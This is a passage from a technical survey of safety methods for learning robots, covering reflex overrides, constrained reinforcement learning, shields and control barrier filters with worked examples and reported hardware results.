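Their system chooses a reflex based on the situation, including what the robot is holding and whether the person is free to move. Designers first measure how safe each reflex is in experiments that reproduce the expected hazards. Vorndamme and colleagues define a reflex as a predefined reaction after an unforeseen collision. By that definition, *Bresa*'s interruption is not a reflex, because it is meant to come before the violation and a learned network triggers it.

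Kuehn and Haddadin (2016), in *An Artificial Robot Nervous System To Teach Robots How To Feel Pain*, copied the nervous system more literally. They modelled a layer of artificial tissue 2 cm thick, filled with simulated nerve cells. The deeper an object presses, the more cells fire. The system sorts contacts into four levels of pain. With no pain, the robot continues its task. With light pain it retracts smoothly, and with moderate pain it retracts faster and further. With severe pain it goes limp and waits for a person to help. They set the strength of the responses by hand and tested them on a real arm with a sensor at its tip. The arm also withdrew from a cup of boiling water.

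Electronic skins can put the trigger close to the sensor. City University of Hong Kong's *Prof. YU Xinge’s Research Team Develops Neuromorphic Robotic e-skin* (2025) describes a robot skin that triggers protective movements under strong or lasting pressure without central processing. The technology site TechSpot reports that the skin compares the pressure with a predefined pain threshold, and that a robot arm covered with it recoiled when the pressure was too high. Each sensor also sends regular pulses, so damage can be detected when the pulses stop. *High-Reliability Thermoreceptors with Minimal Temporal and Spatial Variations Through Photo-Induced Patterning Thermoelectrics* describes a heat-sensitive arm with an even simpler rule, in which a motor makes a predetermined movement when a sensor's voltage passes a threshold.

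*ReflexArc* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave a humanoid robot a whole-body reflex. Touch-sensitive patches cover the places most likely to hit something, such as the elbows, knees and chest. The system locates a dangerous contact within 5 milliseconds, then uses a model of the robot's body to calculate a pose that moves the affected part away while keeping the robot balanced. The command reaches the motors within 10 milliseconds of the contact. Without the reflex, up to 20 milliseconds could pass before the robot's next decision, because its learned policy makes 50 decisions a second.

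Brooks's robot used sonar to avoid contact. The other systems react after contact has begun, and in all of them a designer wrote the rule that triggers the reflex.

### Where the comparison holds, and where it fails

**Speed.** A spinal reflex is fast because its path is short. *Bresa* instead saves time by checking for danger during an action rather than after it. Zhang and colleagues made the actions long so that the robot would make fewer decisions and need less experience to learn. They do not report the delay between the first sign of danger and the response, so it can't be compared with the 20 milliseconds of the human stretch reflex. *ReflexArc* is a closer match, since its reflex bypasses a policy that would have taken longer to respond.

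In an animal's withdrawal reflex, the spinal cord both receives the warning and organises the withdrawal. *Bresa*'s control loop stops the arm quickly, but the escape has to wait for the recovery policy's decision.

This arrangement avoids conflicts because only one module controls the arm at a time. A humanoid, however, needs its task policy for balance even while it withdraws, so the policy and the reflex must act at once and can conflict. Wang and colleagues found that a policy trained to follow a planned motion corrects the withdrawal as if it were an error. To prevent this, they subtracted the reflex movement from the joint positions the policy receives and added it back to the policy's commands. They also trained the policy to act as it would have without the reflex. With these measures, the robot held a withdrawal of about 11 cm, compared with less than 7 cm without them.

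In animals, fast and slow pathways develop together and act on the same muscles, and the withdrawal reflex loses its precision without the brain. Engineers who add a fast safety layer to a finished policy have to coordinate the two themselves. A diagram with a brain, a spinal cord and an arrow for the override leaves out this problem.

**Independence from the goal.** *Bresa*'s recovery policy doesn't take the maze's exit into account, much as a withdrawal reflex moves the hand away from the stove whatever the person was cooking. The recovery policy in He and colleagues' running robot keeps the robot heading for the goal, so it is more like the long-latency reflex, as are the task-preserving and task-relaxing reactions in Vorndamme and colleagues' classification. People have both kinds of response, and the one that takes account of the goal begins only about 30 milliseconds after the one that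 does not, so biology gives no reason to prefer either kind.

Sometimes the safest response also helps with the task. Wang and colleagues point out that a person who catches a foot on a step first pulls it back and then lifts it over. They trained their robot to do the same, and it crossed a threshold and climbed a step without vision.

The withdrawal reflex in animals depends on experience, as the learned reflex in *Bresa* does, and the learning begins in a similar way. A young rat twitches before it can walk properly, and the simulated arm in *Bresa* made 50,000 random pushes before it attempted the maze. Of those pushes, 6,034 caused violations.

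The rat's spinal cord, however, mostly learns which muscle moves which patch of skin. It does not have to learn that burns are harmful, because nociceptors already respond to dangerous heat. *Bresa*'s critic receives positions, speeds, forces and torques, none of which indicates danger by itself, so it has to learn from recorded violations which combinations lead to harm. In the rat experiments, pups given false feedback developed a less accurate reflex, and any learned reflex could have the same problem.

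**Sensation or prediction.** The most important difference is that a withdrawal reflex responds to something already happening to the skin, while *Bresa*'s critic scores a move the robot has not yet made. The reflex can still prevent injury, because nociceptors often respond before the tissue is damaged. The critic can raise the alarm even when the contact force is zero, if it estimates that the next push will end badly. It can also allow a force that would trigger the alarm in other circumstances, which Zhang and colleagues give as its advantage over a simple force check.

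*Bresa* is closer to an animal's learned caution than to its reflexes, because it uses a prediction to do the job that a reflex does in an animal. *Facets and mechanisms of adaptive pain behavior* describes both the withdrawal reflex, which nociceptors trigger, and the predictive adjustment of behaviour. A cook who has been burned before and reaches around a hot pan is acting on a prediction, and the spinal reflex takes over only if that prediction fails.

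A prediction can prevent the harmful contact, but it is harder to check than a reflex. An engineer can test an electronic skin by pressing on it with a known force and seeing whether the arm recoils. To test a critic, the engineer has to know what would happen after each move in every state the robot might reach. False alarms are especially hard to spot. When *Bresa*'s critic rejects a small move, the robot doesn't make it, so its stored experience never shows whether the move was dangerous.

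A designer can read Kuehn and Haddadin's rule and see what will trigger it, although its thresholds may be badly chosen and its sensors can break. A learned critic has no such rule to read, and it may be wrong in situations unlike those in its training even when every sensor works.

The appeal to evolution has the same limit. Natural selection has tested withdrawal reflexes on countless animals in the surroundings where they lived, which is a good reason to put a fast, local override close to a robot's motors. But it is no evidence that a network trained on simulated pushes in one maze will trigger the override at the right times.

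## Safety inside the task policy's own training

Constrained reinforcement learning trains the task policy to choose dangerous moves rarely, while a reflex stops such a move after the policy has chosen it. A safety filter on the cart from the first section would brake when the wall is 5 m away, but a policy trained under a constraint can learn to approach more slowly or take another route. Such a policy needs no override while the robot is running, which avoids the conflict in Wang and colleagues' humanoid, where the task policy worked against the withdrawal reflex. Because training weighs reward against risk over a whole episode, the policy can also learn to take a small risk only when the gain is large.

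### A budget for violations

The designer assigns a safety cost to each unsafe event and sets a limit, d. Training then looks for the policy π that solves this problem:

maximise J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d

J_R is the expected total reward and J_C is the expected total safety cost, both usually discounted. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) uses the standard form of this problem, the *constrained Markov decision process*, which can have several costs, each with its own limit.

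Suppose an episode has a cost of 1 if it contains a violation and 0 otherwise, with no discounting. J_C is then the probability that an episode contains a violation, and a limit of 0.01 allows an average of ten violating episodes in a thousand. The limit restricts only how often violating episodes occur, so the ten could be light knocks in ten different places. The robot could also use a certain corridor in only ten of the thousand episodes, crash there every time, and still meet the limit.

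A designer can assign higher costs to worse events, but safe episodes still offset bad ones in the average. Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, object that a budget on average cost permits rare catastrophic failures. The same problem can arise within a single episode, where a limit on total cost can allow violations at particular points of a flight (*Constrained Differentiable Policy Learning for Safe Quadrotor Navigation*, 2026).

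Discounting loosens the limit further. With a discount factor of 0.99, a violation at step 200 counts as only 0.13 of a violation, so a limit of 0.01 would allow about 75 such violations in a thousand episodes.

The rate of rare violations is also hard to estimate. If the limit is 1% of episodes, a policy exactly at the limit will typically produce between 7 and 13 violations in a thousand episodes, so a thousand episodes can't reliably distinguish it from a policy slightly over the limit. If the limit were one in a million, a thousand episodes would usually contain no violations, whether the policy met the limit or exceeded it tenfold.

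### How the penalty rises and falls

Most methods replace the limit with a penalty that changes during training. The size of the penalty, λ, is the *Lagrange multiplier*, and the policy maximises the *Lagrangian*:

L = J_R(π) − λ (J_C(π) − d)

Training alternates between improving the policy and updating the multiplier:

λ ← max(0, λ + β (J_C(π) − d))

Here β sets the size of each adjustment. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes λ as a learned penalty for violating the constraint, which rises while the policy is over its limit and falls while it is under. Zhang and colleagues had to choose the 250-point collision penalty in the maze themselves, whereas with a Lagrangian the designer chooses the limit and training sets the penalty.

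A robot might have two routes. The short one earns 100 points on average but has a 3% chance of a violation, and the long one earns 80 points with no risk. If at most 1% of episodes may include a violation, the best policy takes the short route one time in three. This policy reaches the limit exactly and earns about 87 points on average.

With multiplier λ, the short route is worth 100 − 0.03λ, so the two routes are equally good when λ is about 667. Below that value the policy should always take the short route, and above it always the long one. If β is 1,000, λ rises by 20 after each update on the short route and falls by 10 after each update on the long one. Starting from 0, λ takes 34 updates to pass 667, and the robot exceeds its limit throughout. After that, λ cycles through 680, 670 and 660, and the robot takes the short route in one update out of three. Its average risk then equals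 the limit, but the policy keeps switching between too risky and too cautious.

A neural network usually can't switch routes in a single update, which makes the swings larger. The penalty for unsafe behavior keeps rising while the policy is still changing, so it is far too high by the time the policy is safe. The policy then stays too cautious until the penalty comes down. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) recorded such swings throughout training on a simulated task.

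They traced the swings to the fact that λ only adds up past excesses, where the excess is J_C − d. Engineers call this integral control. Stooke and colleagues added two terms from the PID (proportional-integral-derivative) controllers common in industry:

λ = K_I × accumulated excess + K_P × current excess + K_D × rate of change of the excess

The constants K set the strength of each term. The K_P term raises the penalty as soon as the cost exceeds the limit and lowers it as soon as the cost falls. The K_D term responds to a rising cost before the limit is reached, although Stooke and colleagues warn that this term can itself cause instability. In their simulated example, the new rule damped the swings and greatly reduced violations. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) uses a controller that also estimates and compensates for disturbances, but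 tests it only in simulation.

*Constrained Policy Optimization*, from 2017, limits each policy update directly. It looks for the policy with the highest estimated reward among those that meet the cost limit and stay close to the current policy. The new policy has to stay close because the estimates come from data the current policy collected. Achiam and colleagues proved a bound on how far one update can exceed the limit:

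J_C(new policy) ≤ d + √(2δ) γε / (1 − γ)²

Here δ is the largest average change allowed in the policy's action probabilities, and γ is the discount factor. The term ε is the largest change in expected future cost, across all states, from using the new policy for one action and then returning to the old one.

The bound can be very loose. With δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the last term is about 1,400 times ε, so an ε of 0.001 would permit an excess of 1.4. Achiam and colleagues tested the method on simulated robots. According to Stooke and colleagues, simpler Lagrangian methods did as well or better in a later comparison.

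### Violations that cut off future reward

Chane-Sane, Leziart and colleagues (2024), in *CaT*, dispensed with the multiplier. Their method, *constraints as terminations*, treats each violation as a chance that the episode ends and the robot loses all further reward. The chance depends on how far the robot exceeds the limit:

chance of termination = p × excess / largest recent excess

The designer sets a maximum chance, p, for each constraint. The four-legged robot Solo-12 had a torque limit of 3 newton-metres at each joint. Suppose a joint uses 3.6 newton-metres, which is 0.6 over the limit, the largest recent excess is 1.2 and p is 0.25. The chance is 0.25 × 0.6/1.2 = 12.5%, and training reduces the value of all reward from that step onwards by 12.5%. After ten such steps in a row, later reward would keep about 26% of its value.

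The termination affects only the scoring. The simulated robot keeps moving, so it can learn to recover from a violation. Chane-Sane and colleagues set p to 1 for knee and body collisions and for excessive foot forces. For the other constraints, they raised p from 0.05 to 0.25 during training so that the robot could explore at first. When they set p to 1 for every constraint, the robot learned nothing, probably because an untrained robot is always breaking some constraint and so never collects reward.

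This method is simple to add to existing training software. The designer can adjust p to discourage violations more or less strongly, but can't set an explicit limit, such as a violation rate of 1%.

### Physical robots trained under limits

Chane-Sane and colleagues trained Solo-12 in simulation and then tested it on real stairs, which it climbed forwards and sideways, a slope, and a platform about as high as its body. They trained each version of the policy four times and gave each resulting policy ten attempts per obstacle, or 160 attempts per version:

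| Version | Success | Time over the torque limit |
|---|---|---|
| Walking speed as a reward | 79.4% | 0.5% |
| Walking speed as a constraint | 90.6% | 1.7% |
| Walking speed as a reward, with style limits on all terrain | 34.4% | 3.7% |

The first version often avoided taking the stairs sideways and succeeded there in only 42.5% of attempts. The second succeeded in 85%, but it exceeded the torque limit for more than three times as long across the course. The third version had to keep its body level even while climbing, so a badly chosen limit reduced success and increased torque violations. External motion-capture cameras tracked the robot's position so that it could look up the height of the ground around it.

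*ECO* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used a Lagrangian to limit the energy consumption of BRUCE, a humanoid 70 cm tall. It allowed 60 joules over 24 seconds, or 2.5 watts, and added a second constraint that kept the gait symmetrical. In ten runs of 10 seconds each, the real robot's motors used 1.75 watts on average. A policy trained with an energy penalty in its reward used 3.91 watts, and a model-based controller used 9.12. Huang and colleagues selected runs at similar speeds, and power varied a lot within each group.

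BRUCE saved energy by changing its whole gait. It walked with straighter knees, lighter steps and less bobbing, although nobody had specified any of these. A filter that checks one action at a time could reject a wasteful step, but it would be unlikely to produce a better gait. In simulation, Huang and colleagues tried nine weights for the energy penalty and found none that worked well. Low weights saved little energy, and high ones made the robot fall.

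In *Smoothness as a Constraint for Stable Humanoid Locomotion*, Panchal, Kleyko and colleagues (2026) extended constraints as terminations to a Unitree G1 humanoid. They limited the torque, speed, acceleration and rate of change of commands at each joint, with much tighter limits for the arms than for the legs. The penalty begins at 70% of a limit, before the policy violates it. Over three runs on the real robot, commands to the upper body changed at an average rate of 0.10 radians per second, compared with 0.25 for a policy rewarded for smoothness and 0.27 for the original termination method.

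In the simulations, a steeper penalty halved the time the robot spent over the upper-body acceleration limit, from 0.10% to 0.05%, but increased its speed error from 0.30 to 0.35 metres per second. When the penalty began at 50% of the limit, training collapsed and the robot exceeded the limit 3.5% of the time.

These three studies show that limits learned in simulation can carry over to real machines. However, the hardware results concern torque, energy and smoothness, which the robot can measure at every step, so training gets constant feedback. None of the studies measured collisions with people, which are rare and give far less feedback.

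### Robots that follow instructions

Researchers have also applied constrained training to *vision-language-action models*, large neural networks that turn camera images and written instructions into robot movements. In *SafeVLA*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) deliberately provoked unsafe behaviour from such a model, then trained it under constraints to avoid that behaviour. According to Papernotes' summary of the paper, the method reduced the cost of violations by 83.58% on tasks where a mobile robot handles objects, while task performance rose by 3.85%.

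*ShieldVLA* (2026) argues that Lagrangian training of these models often leaves some violations or makes the robot too cautious. It trains a safety critic to estimate the feasible set. Training maximises reward in states the critic classifies as safe and teaches recovery near unsafe ones. Across five benchmarks, this reduced the safety cost by an average of 57% and raised the success rate by 13 percentage points compared with *SafeVLA*. The result partly supports separating task learning from safety learning, since a separately learned safety critic improved the training of a single policy.

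### Task first, behaviour second

Freitag, Åkesson and Haghir Chehreghani (2026), in *Decoupling Task and Behavior*, kept one policy but separated its goals in time. They used a reward with two parts:

reward = (1 − w) × task reward + w × behaviour reward

The behaviour reward covers qualities such as low effort and smooth movement. In the first stage its weight, w, is 0, so the robot learns only the task. When the task reward stops improving, the second stage raises w to its target over 200,000 steps. The system stores the two rewards separately, so it can rescore old experience with the new weight instead of discarding it.

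The two-stage method raised the average success rate from 62.1% to 97.6% in four simulated robot-arm tasks with a target weight of 0.25. For a simulated mobile robot, it raised success from 52.4% to 65.8%, averaged over three target weights. The comparison policies, which received the full reward from the start, seem to have struggled largely with exploration, because penalties for effort and jerky movement discourage the attempts a robot needs to learn the task.

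At a target weight of 0.75, success in the arm tasks fell almost to zero with or without staging. A robot that has learned the task can still unlearn it if the final reward favours doing very little.

Freitag and colleagues point out that effort and smoothness have no natural threshold, so a weighted reward may suit them better than a constraint. Collisions do have a natural threshold. Their training order reverses that of *Bresa*, where the critic learns about danger before the robot attempts the task. During the first stage of Freitag and colleagues' training, the robot has no incentive to move gently, which is acceptable in simulation but risky on hardware. They report no tests on a physical robot.

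### Objections and replies

**Competing gradients.** A *gradient* is the direction of change in the network's parameters that increases a quantity, such as reward or cost, fastest. In a Lagrangian method, the policy follows the reward gradient minus λ times the cost gradient, so the two partly cancel when the same change would increase both reward and cost. Adding constraints makes this harder to manage. When Huang and colleagues increased the constraints on the robot BRUCE from two to five, it fell much sooner in simulation, and none of the three algorithms they tried met the limit on collisions between its own limbs. *LOCU* (2026) studies a related problem, in which several constraints push the policy in almost the same direction.

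Chane-Sane and colleagues, by contrast, trained the four-legged robot Solo-12 with more than 60 constraint terms. At each step, their method uses only the largest termination probability from any constraint, so penalties do not add up across constraints. But a four-legged robot is easier to balance than a humanoid, so the method may not be the only reason the training succeeded.

**Unstable multipliers.** PID control reduces the swings in the multiplier, though in some tasks they are manageable without it. Huang and colleagues varied the multiplier's learning rate a hundredfold, and the energy cost settled near 60 joules each time. The problem is worse when a designer wants to control where violations happen. *Feasible Actor-Critic* gives each state its own multiplier, so a robot can't offset crashes in one corridor with safe runs elsewhere. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise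 Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that the network holding these multipliers may penalise safe states near a hazard, or forget penalties for states that are still dangerous. The paper adds a term to the training objective to stabilise the multipliers.

**Violations during training.** The multiplier in *ECO* starts at zero, so the policy initially receives no penalty for exceeding its limits. The usual response is to train in simulation, as was done for all three of the legged robots. *SafeDojo* (2026) instead trains the policy in scenes generated by a learned video model, which also predicts the robot's progress and risk of collision.

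*Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline* (Xue, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) trains a policy from recordings that contain few or no safety violations. A language model turns a written description of the danger into a cautious cost function, and a learned model of the robot's motion then generates imagined violations. In simulated tasks, policies trained this way committed fewer violations than policies trained on the recordings alone. The method depends on how well the motion model predicts events the robot has rarely or never experienced.

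**Retraining when the limit changes.** An engineer can quickly change a safety filter's threshold, but a policy trained to stay under 30 newtons will not automatically adapt to a limit of 20. Huang and colleagues spent about four hours searching for a suitable energy limit, and used different limits for different walking speeds. Supporters of training with explicit limits argue that a limit in joules or newtons is easier to choose than an abstract penalty weight, so designers need fewer attempts. *Not Only Rewards But Also Constraints* (2023) reports training controllers for several legged robots while tuning only one reward coefficient. Panchal and colleagues used one set of limits on five kinds of terrain, but warn that a robot with different motors may need different limits.

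**Constrained training alone does not check actions at run time.** A trained policy may still choose a dangerous action in an unfamiliar situation. *VLSA* (2025) makes this objection to *SafeVLA* and proposes a safety layer that checks actions while the robot runs. Constrained training and run-time checks can be combined. When He and colleagues added their safety network and recovery policy to a constrained policy, they got fewer collisions but also fewer successes.

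## Shields computed from a model of the robot

A limit on average cost still permits some violations, and a learned safety critic can underestimate danger in unfamiliar states. These methods cannot rule out a violation that must never happen, such as an arm striking a person's head, and neither can testing. Ruling it out requires a proof that covers every state the robot could reach, and the proof needs a model of how the robot and its surroundings behave. A shield uses this model to check each action and correct the unsafe ones.

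### Safety as a game

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the idea with a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres. Water flows out at 0 to 1 litre per second and, while a valve is open, flows in at 1 to 2 litres per second. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and each new valve setting must last at least three seconds to limit wear. A learner operates the valve and tries to save energy.

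The shield is computed from a game between the learner and the water. In each turn, the water flows at any rate the model allows, and the learner opens or closes the valve. An algorithm first removes the unsafe states. It then removes every state in which every valve setting could lead to a removed state, and repeats this step until nothing changes. From the remaining states, the learner can always avoid a violation, whatever the inflow. These states are the feasible set under the worst behaviour in the model, and the shield allows only actions that are certain to keep the system inside it.

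The game for the tank has 602 states. The resulting shield does not open the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres, because three seconds of inflow could add 6 litres. When the tank is nearly empty, the shield opens the valve until the level reaches 4 litres, because the tank could lose 3 litres if the valve were closed for three seconds.

Alshiekh and colleagues prove that no violation occurs as long as the tank behaves as the model allows. They also prove that the shield blocks an action only if that action could make a violation unavoidable under some behaviour in the model. Neither proof depends on how the learner works. But the guarantee would lapse if a faulty pipe delivered 3 litres per second.

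A shield can either give the learner a list of safe actions or replace an unsafe action after the learner chooses it. A shield that replaces actions has to stay on after training, because the finished policy may still choose actions that the shield has always corrected.

### A barrier in front of the wall

The joints of a robot arm move continuously, so a finite shield would first have to divide their positions and speeds into cells. A *control barrier function* avoids this. It is a quantity, h, that is positive while the robot is safe and zero at the limit. The filter requires that

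rate of change of h ≥ −α h

where α is a positive constant. The closer h is to zero, the more slowly it may fall, so it never becomes negative. *Control Barrier Functions* (2019) states the main theorem: if such a function exists for a system, the system can be kept safe.

For the cart approaching a wall, h can be the distance to the wall, d. With α = 1 per second, the cart may approach at 20 metres per second when it is 20 m away, but at only 3 metres per second when it is 3 m away. The brakes need time to reduce the speed, v, so the designer applies the same rule to the margin between the allowed speed and the actual speed, d − v. The result is a limit on acceleration:

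acceleration ≤ α²d − 2αv

With α = 1, the limit is d − 2v. Suppose the cart is travelling at 10 metres per second, its brakes can slow it by at most 10 metres per second squared, and the task policy requests an acceleration of 2:

| Distance to the wall | Highest acceleration allowed (m/s²) | What the filter does |
|---|---|---|
| 30 m | +10 | Passes the request unchanged |
| 21 m | +1 | Reduces the acceleration to 1 |
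| 20 m | 0 | Holds the speed constant |
| 15 m | −5 | Brakes at half strength |
| 10 m | −10 | Brakes at full strength |
| 7 m | −13 | Has no valid action |

If the cart coasts towards the wall, the filter starts to brake at 20 m. Braking peaks at about 3.7 m/s², and the cart slows so gradually that it never quite reaches the wall. With α = 2, braking starts at 10 m and peaks at 7.4 m/s². With α = 3, it starts at 6.7 m and would have to reach 11 m/s², which is more than the brakes can deliver. The designer therefore has to choose an α that keeps the required braking within the brakes' limit.

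The last row shows another drawback of this simple barrier. At 7 m, full braking would still stop the cart in 5 m, but the cart is already moving faster than the filter's rule allows, so the proof does not cover this case.

A robot arm has many joints and limits, so its filter solves a small optimisation problem, a *quadratic program*, at every step. As *Survey Paper on Control Barrier Functions* (2024) explains, the program finds the smallest change to the proposed action that makes it meet the conditions.

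The designer can add new safety conditions without retraining the policy. In *Achieving Safe Control Online through Integration of Harmonic Control Lyapunov-Barrier Functions*, Fawn and Scheutz (2025) trained a simulated arm to cross an empty table and then added obstacles. Their filter replaced each unsafe velocity with the nearest safe one, and the arm avoided the obstacles. If an obstacle covers the goal, safety takes priority and the arm never reaches the goal.

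### Barrier filters on real robots

*Safe Execution of RL Policies via Acceleration-based CBF-QP Constraint Enforcement* (Muraccioli, Cariou and colleagues, 2026) tested a barrier filter on two physical robots. The first was a seven-jointed Kinova arm whose policy had no safety training. In normal use, the filter did not measurably change the arm's path. When the arm started from an unfamiliar pose, the policy alone drove a joint past its limit and triggered an emergency shutdown, but with the filter the arm stayed within its limits.

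The second robot was a Unitree H1 humanoid. Its walking policy came from constraints as terminations, the training method that Chane-Sane and colleagues used on Solo-12. Muraccioli and colleagues ran the robot for about a minute in each condition and counted violations per second across all joints. They tried two versions of the filter, one that stayed close to the policy's motor torques and one that stayed close to the accelerations those torques would produce:

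| Limit | Policy alone | Filter matching torques | Filter matching accelerations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint position | 0.02 | 0 | 0 |
| Joint speed | 1.05 | 0.80 | 1.32 |
| Torque | 8.97 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 10.04 | 0.80 | 1.32 |

Training under constraints had left about ten violations per second on the real robot, and the filter removed most of them. But nearly all the improvement was in torque violations, which a simple cap on the motor commands could probably have reduced as well. Speed violations fell slightly with one version of the filter and rose with the other.

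In simulation, both versions eliminated violations. The results differ on the real robot because the model is inaccurate. The manufacturer's description of the H1 had the mass wrong by more than 8 kg, over a tenth of the robot's weight, and the corrected model was still imperfect. The filter also estimates outside forces with a short delay, which Muraccioli and colleagues think contributes to the speed violations when a foot hits the ground.

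*Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (Xu, Tabuada and colleagues, 2016) had already shown that a disturbed system is guaranteed to stay only within an enlarged version of the safe set. For a speed limit, Muraccioli and colleagues prove that the speed exceeds the limit by at most the largest acceleration error divided by α. If the error is never more than 0.5 radians per second squared and α is 10 per second, a joint that starts within its limit can exceed it by at most 0.05 radians per second.

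The proof also covers only the limits the designer has written down. In a simulated test, Muraccioli and colleagues commanded the humanoid to walk too fast. Without the filter, 84% of runs ended at a joint limit and 16% in a collision between parts of the robot's body. With the filter, every run ended in a fall, because none of the limits concerned balance. The robot stayed up slightly longer with the filter, for a median of about 3 seconds instead of 2.6.

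On uneven simulated ground, the conditions sometimes conflicted, leaving the quadratic program without a solution. The robot then either damped its joints or followed the policy with capped torques until a solution existed again, but neither response guarantees safety.

### Backup plans and backward calculation

A shield can also use a model to keep an escape plan ready. *A Universal Policy Wrapper With Guarantees* (Malaniya, Bolychev and Osinenko, 2026) describes the *Simplex architecture*, which switches from an unverified controller to a certified backup when a monitor predicts a loss of safety. A *predictive filter* instead plans its own backup. Before each action, it uses the model to look for a plan that begins with that action and ends in a state where the robot can safely remain. If it finds one, the robot carries out the action and the filter stores the rest of the plan. Otherwise,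 the filter changes the action or follows the plan it stored earlier.

Suppose the cart is 5.3 m from the wall and moving toward it at 10 m/s, and its policy makes 50 decisions a second. Holding that speed for one more decision would leave 5.1 m. The cart needs 5 m to stop under full braking, so the filter accepts the action. The next such action would leave only 4.9 m, so the filter rejects it and brakes, and the cart stops 10 cm from the wall.

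This filter starts braking about 15 m later than the barrier filter with α = 1, but it depends heavily on the model being accurate. If the brakes decelerated the cart at only 9.5 m/s² instead of 10 m/s², the cart would need 5.26 m to stop and would hit the wall at about 1.8 m/s. A practical filter therefore needs a margin for error.

*Reachability analysis* calculates the feasible set in advance. It works backwards from the violations, as in the water-tank game, but it handles continuous motion. For the cart, this gives the stopping distance from the first section. A filter that uses the exact boundary can leave the task policy's actions unchanged until the last safe moment.

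For most robots, the standard calculation uses a grid. With 100 points per variable, the cart's distance and speed require 10,000 points. An arm with seven joints has seven positions and seven speeds, so it would require 10²⁸ points. Researchers often train a network to approximate the set instead, but the approximation lacks the same proof.

### Limiting the choice of actions

ATACOM ("acting on the tangent space of the constraint manifold") changes which actions the task policy can choose, while the filters above correct actions after the policy has chosen them. Its developers, Puze Liu, Davide Tateo and two colleagues, explain the method in Robohub's *Robot reinforcement learning* (2021).

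If a robot's hand must stay on the surface of a sphere, ATACOM offers the policy only movements along the surface at each point, so the policy can explore freely without choosing a movement that leaves it. The *constraint manifold* generalizes this surface to the set of all states that satisfy the constraints. A limit such as "stay at least 10 cm from the table" does not define a surface by itself, so ATACOM adds a variable for the remaining room and requires the distance to equal 10 cm plus that room.

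Real controllers move the robot in small straight steps, so it gradually drifts off a curved surface. On a sphere with a radius of 1 m, a step of 1 cm ends 0.05 mm above the surface, but a thousand uncorrected steps would carry the hand almost 5 cm away. ATACOM adds a correction that pulls the robot back toward the surface in proportion to the error. In simulated air hockey, two robots learned good policies with few violations.

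The method needs constraints written as equations, and its guarantee is strongest when those constraints involve only variables the robot controls directly, such as its joint positions. Liu and colleagues also acknowledge that safety at every step does not ensure safety in the long run. They give the example of prey that avoids each nearby predator but ends up surrounded. A feasible set that accounts for every possible movement of the predators would exclude the positions from which they can trap the prey.

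### Learning to walk with few falls

Some researchers have used an approximate model to protect a real robot while it learns. *Learning Locomotion Skills Safely in the Real World* (Yang, 2022), from Google, describes a four-legged robot with a task policy and a separate recovery policy, as in *Recovery RL*. A *trigger set* replaces the safety critic. It contains states in which the robot is close to falling, for example because its body is too low or tilted too far, but the recovery policy can still prevent the fall.

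When the robot enters the trigger set, the recovery policy takes over. An approximate model then predicts the robot's movement, and the task policy regains control only if all predicted states are safe.

The robot learned an energy-efficient walk and a narrow "catwalk" without falling during training. For the efficient walk, the time it spent under the recovery policy dropped from 20% to almost zero. Balancing on two legs was harder, and the robot had to practise in simulation first. It fell four times on hardware and still used the recovery policy 67.5% of the time at the end, down from 82.5%.

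This is good evidence that a model can protect a robot during real training, but it does not prove that the robot cannot fall. The theoretical analysis did not account for nonlinear motion or uncertainty in the environment. The team also adjusted the trigger set on the real robot and tuned some of the switching rules by hand.

### Adding guarantees to learned policies

*RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) proposes a way to combine learned policies with formal guarantees. It trains a task policy and a backup policy, and sets a limit on the total probability of a violation. The shield divides this limit among the steps. If an episode has 100 steps and the limit is 1%, each step might receive 0.01%. The shield accepts an action only if the risk of taking it and then following the backup policy is below that step's share.

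*Recovery RL*'s critic instead estimates the risk of continuing with the combined task and recovery policies. It may therefore reject an action that would be safe if the backup policy took over immediately afterwards. Goodall and Belardinelli prove that their total limit holds for any task policy, provided that the backup policy is safe enough at the start and every risk check is correct. The guarantee then depends on how the system calculates the risk:

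| Version of *RECREG* | What it needs | What Goodall and Belardinelli prove |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | The true probability of every outcome | The limit holds from the start of training |
| Model-based | A model estimated from enough experience of every action in every state | The limit holds with high probability once the model is accurate enough |
| Model-free | A learned safety critic that has converged | The limit holds in the long run |

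The requirement for "enough experience" can be enormous. The number of times the robot must try each action in each state grows with

(horizon / permitted error)² × number of states

With a horizon of 20 steps, a permitted error of 0.001 and 1,000 states, this comes to 400 billion, before constants and a logarithmic factor. The guarantee does not cover any violations that happen while the robot collects this experience.

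In practice, the learned versions needed far less. They met the safety target in almost all of the small simulated worlds, and most of the exceptions were in the larger of these worlds. Goodall and Belardinelli also prove that the task policy converges to the best policy the shield allows, and Oh and colleagues prove a related result for training under a safety filter. A version of *RECREG* with neural networks reduced violations in video games and simulated navigation, but its guarantee holds only if the learned model is accurate. Goodall and Belardinelli did not test this version on a physical robot.

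Malaniya and colleagues' *CALF-Wrapper* instead guarantees that the robot reaches its goal. It combines a trained task policy with a fallback controller already proven to reach the goal. The wrapper uses the task policy whenever its critic's value exceeds the previous record by a set amount, and otherwise normally uses the fallback. If the value starts at −100, cannot exceed 0 and must rise by 5 each time, this can happen at most 20 times. The wrapper also occasionally uses the task policy at random, but does so less and less often and eventually stops. Once both uses of the task policy have ended, the fallback stays in control and takes the robot to the goal.

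In a simulated pendulum task, the best-trained task policy reached the goal in 77% of trials. The most cautious setting of the wrapper reached it in 100% and earned a higher average score than either the task policy or the fallback alone. The theorem does not rule out violations, because a robot could hit several obstacles on its way to the goal and still satisfy it. The method would also be of little use in the maze, because a controller proven to find the way out would already have solved the hardest part of the task.

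### When the robot has to touch things

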